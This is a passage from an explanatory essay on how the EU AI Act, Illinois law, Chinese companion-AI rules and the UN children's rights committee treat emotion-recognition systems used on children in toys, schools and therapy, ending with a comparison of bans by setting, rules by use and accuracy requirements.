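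At home, it may be unclear who has to tell a child that a toy is reading their emotions. The duty falls on whoever uses the system under their own authority for purposes that aren't private, which excludes the parents. A company that scores the child's face on its own servers may count as a user, and the Commission gives the example of a computer game that warns players before reading their emotions. If all the processing happens inside the toy and only the parents control it, the manufacturer could argue that nobody has to notify the child.

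### Research and the delayed duties

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A university team that builds its own stress detector and studies it in a school can therefore probably rely on the research exemption, but is still subject to data protection law and ethical standards.

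A study that uses a commercial program, as the Kaspar project did with FaceReader, has a weaker legal position because the program was not developed solely for research. A company that wanted to try out its boredom detector in a school would be in a still weaker position, because the Act's procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions does not lift the bans in Article 5.

Emotion recognition systems that fall outside the ban generally count as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines include in this category a smartwatch that uses voice and heart rate to tell its wearer whether she is sad or bored, even if nobody else sees the result. A toy that told only the child what emotion it had inferred would be less intrusive than one that alerted her parents, but it would probably still be high-risk.

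Manufacturers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, allow human oversight and state how accurate their systems are. The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, a company can sell a mood-reading toy without meeting these requirements, though data protection and consumer law still apply. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a manufacturer that honestly reports a mediocre result might still comply.

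### Illinois, China and the UN

Illinois takes almost the opposite approach to Europe. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which became law in August 2025, forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states, hold therapeutic conversations, or make independent therapeutic decisions. The state can fine them up to $10,000 per violation.

Therapy is one of the few purposes that can justify emotion recognition in an EU school, but Illinois prohibits emotion recognition in therapy. A psychologist there could not use a robot to infer an autistic child's distress, however accurate it was, though this law would not stop a teacher from using one to detect boredom. The Illinois rule protects patients from therapists who defer to a score, but it also rules out a tool that might help a therapist notice when a child who doesn't speak wants to stop.

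China regulates AI that imitates human personality and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The rules took effect in July 2026 and require safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly people.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator (国家互联网信息办公室) published a draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, that covered interaction by text, images, sound and video. It would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The worry behind this proposal is nearly the opposite of the European one. A companion that talks to a lonely child for hours and ignores signs of despair may be more dangerous than one that pays attention to them.

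Protecting users doesn't always conflict with limiting what companies infer about them. If a child tells a toy that she wants to hurt herself, her words are enough reason to respond, without any analysis of her pulse or face. A company can also limit playing time with a clock. It is harder to decide how far companies should look for vulnerability that users haven't mentioned. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final Chinese measures for relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose adding mental condition. To assess mental condition, a provider would have to ask users about it or infer it, creating the sensitive information that privacy rules try to limit.

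In its General Comment No. 25 (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors how countries apply the Convention on the Rights of the Child, called on countries to prohibit companies from using emotional analytics to promote products to children. It also asked them to prohibit practices that manipulate or interfere with children's freedom of thought, and gave emotional analytics and inference as examples. These recommendations are not limited to schools, so they would cover a toy that used a child's sadness to sell her something.

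General comments guide governments but do not bind them as a treaty does. This one is also too broad in places. For example, the committee asks countries to ensure that automated systems are not used to influence children's behaviour or emotions. Taken literally, this would rule out a robot that sings to a frightened child before an injection, which the committee probably did not intend.

### Setting, use or accuracy

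Supporters of banning emotion inference in particular settings, such as schools, start with the imbalance of power. A pupil cannot easily refuse a robot that her school has installed, and the people who see its scores may also grade or discipline her. Such a ban is easy to apply, because a head teacher needs to know only whether the robot infers feelings from faces or bodies, not whether its test results are convincing. The ban would also protect pupils from accurate detectors, which matters if inferring their feelings is itself an intrusion.

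The weakness of this approach is that imbalances of power don't depend only on the setting. A child in a hospital bed or in the home of a controlling parent may have less freedom to object than a pupil. The EU's lawmakers also justified the ban by citing the poor reliability of emotion recognition, the subject of the scientific dispute over faces described earlier, but the software is no more reliable in a clinic or a bedroom.

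Rules by use would govern what happens to the result. The European Commission already takes this approach in a few cases. Call-centre staff may practise with emotion recognition if managers who make decisions about them don't see the results and the practice has no effect on their jobs. Trainee actors and teachers may use it in role play if it can't affect their assessment. By the same reasoning, a robot could be allowed to offer a pupil a break if it immediately erased the score. But trainees can understand the exercise far better than a six-year-old can. Pupils and parents also can't see whether a robot has erased a score, so a rule by use would need regular inspections, whereas a ban needs only a check that the software is absent.

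A rule based on proven accuracy would let manufacturers sell a detector only after it had worked in its intended setting on children it was not trained on. They would have to report precision as well as accuracy, because most of an accurate detector's flags can still be wrong, as in the earlier school example. None of the emotion or stress detectors described so far has passed such a test. For now, this rule would keep them out of schools, as the ban does, and also out of hospitals and toys.

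An accuracy rule is difficult to apply because a regulator would have to decide whose account of the child's feelings is correct. The child, a parent and a therapist often give different accounts, and a manufacturer would prefer the labels that its software matches best. The rule also fails to protect a child who wants to keep a feeling to herself, because a more accurate detector makes the feeling harder to hide.

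The AI Act requires the European Commission to review its list of bans every year, so the list could change. If a detector someday worked well with children, its makers could ask for an exception. They would still have to explain why a pupil should accept having her feelings read at school just because the software is accurate.
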